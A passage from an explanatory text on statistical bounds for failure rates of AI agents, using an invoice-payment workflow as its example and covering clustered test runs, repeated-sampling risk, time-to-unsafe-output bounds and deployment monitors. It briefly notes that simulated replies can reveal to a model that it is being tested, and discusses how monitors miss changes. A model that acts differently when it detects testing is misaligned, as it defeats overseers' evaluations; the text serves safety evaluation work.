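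The company can reduce the problem by running the payment workflow on copies of live invoices while withholding the payments. The model then sees no artificial invoice numbers or invented suppliers. This works well for the steps before payment, but less well for agents that need replies from real people or websites, because a simulated reply may again show the model that it is being tested.

### Runs that come in groups

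Test runs that share an input or a memory file tend to fail together. Suppose each group contains m runs, and the scores of any two runs in the same group have correlation ρ. The observed failure rate over n runs then has variance

[p(1 − p)/n] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For groups of 10 with ρ = 0.3, the second factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. So 1,000 runs estimate p about as precisely as 270 independent runs would (1,000/3.7 ≈ 270).

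Running version B ten times on each of 100 invoices produces nearly this much correlation, 0.27, because hard invoices fail repeatedly. If the tester ignores the grouping and applies the Clopper–Pearson formula to all 1,000 runs, the 95% bound falls below the true p in 19% of campaigns. With 1,000 different invoices, the bound falls below p in only 2.8% of campaigns.

The bound becomes valid again if the tester treats each group as a single observation and scores it as 1 if any run in it failed. After 100 clean groups, the 95% upper bound on the probability that a group contains a failure is 0.0295. This bound also holds for the failure probability p, because the average share of failed runs per group cannot exceed the share of groups with at least one failure. The runs within a group may depend on each other in any way, as long as the groups are i.i.d.

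A tester who can justify an upper limit on ρ can calculate a lower bound on the probability of at least one failure in a group. If K is the number of failures in the group, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Pr(K > 0) ≥ (E K)²/E(K²), where E denotes the average. For ρ = 0.3 and small p, the right-hand side is about 10p/3.7, or 2.7p.

| Assumption about 1,000 clean runs in groups of 10 | 95% upper bound on p |
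|---|---|
| All runs are independent | 0.0030 |
| The correlation within groups is at most 0.3 | 0.011 |
| None about runs in the same group | 0.030 |

A test record with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so a limit of 0.3 has to come from other evidence. Using a new invoice for every run is usually better.

*TAF-MED* (2026) tests whether models keep refusing over three-turn conversations about self-treatment, and it also keeps groups whole. It calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which builds 5,000 artificial datasets by drawing complete scenarios from the real data with replacement. Each scenario includes all three turns and every model's responses. This accounts for the dependence between turns, but if the test recorded no failures, the interval would have zero width, like the normal interval.

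### Repeated use

A small failure probability can still mean frequent failures. If p, the probability that a run fails, is 0.001 and the workflow runs 10,000 times a day, the expected number of failures is 10 a day. This holds even if the runs depend on each other, because the expected total is the sum of the expected values for each run. Dependence can change how the failures are spread over time, so there might be none for a month and then 300 in one day.

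Risk also accumulates when the same prompt is used repeatedly. If each output is unsafe with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of at least one unsafe output in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For q = 0.001 and k = 1,000, this is 63%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses this formula to argue that tests at temperature 0 underestimate risk, in line with the results of Angell and colleagues. In its experiments, models with more safety training rarely failed at temperature 0, and most of their remaining risk came from prompts that a temperature-0 test would classify as safe.

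The formula requires the q of the particular prompt, and using the average instead can give the wrong answer. If the company processes one randomly chosen invoice ten times with version B, the average of 0.00542 gives a 5.3% chance of at least one wrong payment. The true chance is 1.9%, because 98% of invoices never fail.

### Predicting the time to an unsafe output

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study T, the position of the first unsafe output when a prompt is sampled repeatedly. Their method gives each new prompt a lower bound L, chosen so that T ≥ L for a required share of prompts, such as 90%. If a prompt's outputs were independent and each was unsafe with a known probability of 0.001, the largest such L would be 106, because the first 105 would all be safe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁵, which is just above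 0.90.

In reality the probability is unknown and many prompts show no unsafe output within any affordable number of samples. For these, the tester learns only that T is larger than the number drawn. Statisticians call such observations censored, and know them from medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. The method handles them in four steps:

1. Draw many outputs for each training prompt, and train a model to predict from a prompt's text when the first unsafe output will come. The model gives several candidate bounds, from cautious to bold.
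2. Take separate calibration prompts and select some at random for sampling, giving those with high predicted bounds a lower chance of selection because they need more outputs. Sample each selected prompt up to its predicted bound, with a cap.
3. Weight each selected prompt by one divided by its selection probability, and estimate the share of prompts that fail before each candidate bound. A failure on a prompt with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times.
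4. Choose the boldest candidate for which the estimated share is at most 10%, provided that all more cautious ones also pass.

The finite-sample guarantee is somewhat weaker than 90%. With n calibration prompts, a largest weight of γ, and probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the theorem guarantees coverage of

0.90 − √[(2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n].

Davidov and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B complete sentences from a toxicity benchmark. They generated about 30 million responses and used a classifier as the judge, without correcting for its errors. In the main experiment, n was about 19,900. For δ = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage is 86.8% if γ is 1 and 72.4% if γ is 10. The observed coverage was close to 90% at every budget tested.

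The guarantee allows successive outputs for one prompt to depend on each other, so T could count the attempts of an attacker who bases each one on the last reply. But the prompts must be i.i.d., and the process that produces the attempts must be the same in calibration and use. An attacker who is cleverer than the one used in calibration may therefore succeed in fewer attempts than the bound.

The 90% coverage is an average over prompts, so the bound can be useless for the prompts that matter. In version B, a tester could assign every invoice a bound of one million runs. That bound would be valid at the 90% level because 98% of invoices never lead to a wrong payment, yet a hard invoice fails after 3.7 runs on average. Davidov and colleagues warn that the coverage may not hold within a group of prompts selected for unusually high or low bounds. A company that used L as a usage limit would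 also have to accept that up to 10% of prompts may produce an unsafe output before reaching that limit.

### Monitoring and renewal

After deployment, the company can check a random sample of live runs. The inputs in this sample are ones the workflow actually receives, and a confidence sequence lets the company look at the results whenever it likes. If p changes over time but the runs are independent, a clean record still bounds the *average* failure probability over the period. This holds because the probability of a clean record, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)⋯(1 − p_n), is at most (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average of the p_i.

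This average may hide a recent change. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound on the average is 0.0030, but the bound from the last 100 runs alone is 0.0295. A shorter window reflects a change sooner but gives a looser bound.

Zhang and Kang propose a monitor that takes the 95% quantile of the last 100 risk scores and smooths it over time. With 0/1 scores, that quantile is 1 if more than five of the 100 runs failed and 0 otherwise. For version B it would almost always be zero, so it would reveal nothing about p. (Their coding agent failed about 14% of the time, so the quantile should nearly always be 1, but they report an average bound of 0.158.)

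Counting rare failures is a slow way to detect change. Suppose the company raises an alarm when 1,000 checked runs of version B include 12 or more wrong payments. About 1% of batches trigger a false alarm, but if p doubles, each batch has only a 40% chance of triggering the alarm. A change can show up sooner in the checker's rejections. If the share of hard invoices doubles to 4%, rejections at the first attempt rise from 6.7% to 8.4%. At 10,000 runs a day, that is about 170 extra rejections, nearly seven standard deviations, and the company can see them within a day without judging any payments. However, a new kind of error that the checker always passes would not increase the rejections.

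Other monitors are designed to stop individual runs. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) presents *Recast*, a framework that estimates at each turn how many turns remain before a conversation becomes unsafe. In the experiments, it predicted 88.3% of violations before they happened. The value of such warnings also depends on how many are false.

The company has to renew the bound after any change to the model, prompts, sampling settings, tools or safeguards, and after any sign that the inputs have shifted. If a provider can update a model without notice, it is also sensible to renew the bound at fixed intervals. Bensalem and colleagues suggest stating in advance the conditions under which a system may operate. For example, the payment workflow could send a person any invoice that is in an untested language or from a new supplier, which would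 keep the live inputs closer to the tested ones.

Each renewal adds another chance of issuing a bound that is too low. If the company issues twelve 95% bounds a year from independent tests, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 46%. To have 95% confidence in all twelve together, it can limit each bound's error probability to 0.05/12. Showing that p is at most 0.003 then takes 1,825 clean runs per renewal instead of 998. If the input distribution is written as a program, as in *Lumos*, the company can generate new test inputs automatically, but it still has to run the workflow and judge the results each time.
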